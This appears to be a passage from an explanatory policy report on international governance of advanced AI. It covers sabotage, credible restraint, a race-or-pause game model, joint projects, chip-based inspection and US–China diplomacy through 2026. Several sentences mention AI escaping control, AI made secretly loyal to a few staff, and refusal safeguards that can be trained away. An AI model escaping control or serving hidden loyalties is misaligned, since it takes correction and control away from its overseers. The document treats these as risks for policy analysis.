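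Developers could make sabotage harder by spreading their computing over many sites. A training run the size of the largest in 2026 would use about 100,000 advanced chips for two or three months. At a single site, those chips would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes. Spread across a hundred sites, they would draw only 2 megawatts at each, about as much as a hospital. The sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data, which would slow training, but an attacker would have to find a hundred targets. Destroying a data centre would also leave copies of the model intact elsewhere.

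Past sabotage has mostly just caused delays. Iran soon replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A delay of a year or two could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

### Restraint by the leader

The leading country could instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. Doing so would be in its own interest, because a war with China would do the United States severe harm even if it won.

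A leading state's promise not to dominate its rivals has to remain believable after AI has made that state much more powerful. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion with a neutral body and would lose the money if it broke the promise. The deposit would be about 3% of its annual output now, but only 0.1% after its economy had doubled five times. A restrained president also cannot guarantee that an aggressive successor would keep the promise.

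A government could not prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive government would spend at least as much to look harmless. The aggressive one has even more to gain from avoiding an early war, since it hopes to dominate everyone later. Public promises are a little more credible because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a rival, and other countries could do little to punish a leading country that no longer needed them.

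A state would signal most convincingly that it will not dominate others by making itself unable to, for example by building AI that refuses to help. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. The AI might also help to build a successor without the restriction, or make scientific discoveries that its owners later turned into weapons.

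Rivals may not need complete reassurance, however. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI could ever bring a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy its rivals. If these are independent, the overall danger is 12.5%. By the rule Patell and Guest use, a rival that considers domination five times as bad as war would attack only if the danger exceeded 20%. Modest reassuring signals might keep the danger it sees below that level.

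Any promise would have to cover private companies too. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### When stopping serves a state's own interest

A moratorium would ask every country to stop, including the leader. Critics argue that it cannot last, because each state would do better to keep racing whatever its rivals did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a game in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The game has five variables:

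- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- W is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1. If W is 1, the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, which both states suffer. A safe win is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less an advantage in capability helps.
- *s* is the chance that a state's superintelligence is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

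A state's expected payoff, with *s*′ as its rival's level of safety, is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − W) − (1 − *s*′)C]

In this example, two states are equally capable (Δ = 0), with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance in the model is 82%. The racer's payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. Each cell of the table lists state A's payoff first.

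| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

Each state does better by matching the other's choice to pause or race. A shared pause and a shared race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

With the other values unchanged, each state races regardless of what its rival does if the harm from losing control, C, is below about 1.6, and pauses regardless if C is above about 8.9. Trust matters only between those values. A smaller prize, W, lowers the C needed for a stable shared pause, to about 0.3 when W is 0.5.

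An unequal race is harder to stop. If C is still 3 and W is 1 but one state leads by 0.2, the leader does best to pause whatever the other state does. The state behind then gets 0.15 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so it races, and it is the one that needs to be persuaded to pause.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys with widely varying answers. With a 5% risk, a shared pause would need a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6. The model also treats a pause as a slower, perfectly safe way to build superintelligence, so one state still wins in the end. The model therefore doesn't directly support a permanent ban, or a pause too short to make AI safe.

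Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and his coauthors believe this perception is growing. They cite a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group to which two of the seven belong, in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But Chesterman describes a retreat afterwards. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and many people at that year's summit compared it to a trade show.

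### Building it together

Countries could also develop the most powerful AI jointly, so that none had to fear another's project. Proposals differ mainly in who would control it.

One model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a single vote each among dozens. CERN also publishes its results, and publishing AI results could make dangerous methods available to everyone.

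In 2025 Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought suggested learning from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Votes depended on each country's share of the investment, and the United States began with 61%. This arrangement might attract the leading country, but China could see little difference between an international project under American control and an American one.

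Miotti and two colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, refused. A country that trailed in AI might object for the same reason if the leading country kept its best models while everyone else submitted to inspection.

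Interest in joint projects is low. Chesterman writes that when UN members discussed AI in 2024, they neither wanted an ambitious new institution nor had the money for one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that American policymakers have shown more interest in a national "Manhattan Project", which an official US commission recommended in 2024. The three warn that rivals could easily see such a project from space and might attack it.

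A joint project would also concentrate power. If it were the only one of its kind, nobody outside could resist it, and a few of its staff might make the AI secretly loyal to themselves. Members could divide control by each holding part of the key that unlocks the model. The rules for using the key would matter more than the number of countries that joined. If any four of seven members could unlock the model, four allies could seize it, but if all seven had to agree, any one of them could block its use in an emergency.

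### What inspectors would have to see

Patell and Guest point out that a worried rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to help dominate it, and that no other systems exist.

Chips are the easiest part to check. Governments could register every advanced chip, record each sale and confirm that owners had scrapped old ones. Chips could also report their location by timing signals from known places. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Cameras that reveal tampering could show whether the chips stayed in place.

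Power use would help inspectors find large undeclared data centres. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know where the power goes.

Training runs would be the hardest activity to inspect. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or train a new model, and a company would not want foreign inspectors to read its code. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that an AI could read the code and report only whether it broke the rules, but both countries would have to trust that AI. Special hardware could instead limit what the chips do, but its designers think it may take several years to develop.

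| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Amount inspectors must not miss | About 8 kg of plutonium | About 100,000 chips for one of the largest runs of 2026 |
| How that amount changes | Hardly at all | Falls every year as software improves |
| Signs of forbidden work | Radioactive traces, highly enriched uranium | Few, since permitted work uses the same chips |
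| Finished product | A bomb, which takes more material to duplicate | A file that anyone who has it can copy |

AI is in some ways easier to inspect than nuclear weapons. A hundred thousand chips are much harder to hide than eight kilograms of plutonium, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. But if software efficiency keeps tripling each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 of the same chips in four years, drawing about 2.5 megawatts. A treaty based on today's numbers would soon fail to cover most of the training runs it was meant to prevent, so its limits would have to fall every year and inspectors would have to visit ever smaller sites.

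Nuclear inspection has also failed to detect secret programmes, the task that would matter most for AI. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme. The inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

### Agreements by December 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after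 the change of government in Washington. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) points out that the two countries went more than two years without official talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them.

In September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

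Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

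None of this limits how powerful either country's AI may become. An incident channel could still prevent a war, for example by letting one government explain that an attack came from a malfunctioning AI.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. His request is not binding. He made it at a summit in Barbados, whose declaration urged governments and companies to invest in AI in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

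In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. Neither document binds any government or company. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. In September President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

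### If AI levels off, and if it keeps rising

If AI stopped at about the power of one large state, sabotage would not be worth the risk of nuclear war, because it would only prevent the rise of a rival no stronger than those that states already live with. A leading state's promises of restraint would be easier to believe, because it would still need trade and allies and so would have a reputation to lose. A moratorium would also be easier to keep, since the winner of an AI race would gain less, though states would have less reason to want one unless AI of that strength could escape control. Other countries could resist a joint project that went wrong, and a violation that inspectors missed would lead to one more great power.

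But nobody would know in advance that AI would level off. A government that expected AI to keep growing more powerful might attack a project that would never have threatened its survival. So inspections and a working incident channel would be worth having even if AI did level off.

If AI kept growing more powerful, sabotage would have to succeed repeatedly against systems that were getting better at defending themselves. Promises and deposits would restrain the leader less as it became too powerful for others to punish. That would leave only restrictions built into the AI, which developers cannot yet make reliable. Of these approaches, only a joint project would let several countries share control of superintelligence once it existed. They would have to agree on how to share control beforehand, because whoever held the AI afterwards might have no reason to share it.

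The case for a moratorium would be strongest here, but states would also be most tempted to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty without inspections or the threat of force would fail, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They are probably right, so sabotage is more useful for punishing violations of an agreement than for replacing one. The best time to start inspections is while the largest training runs still need data centres that satellites can see.
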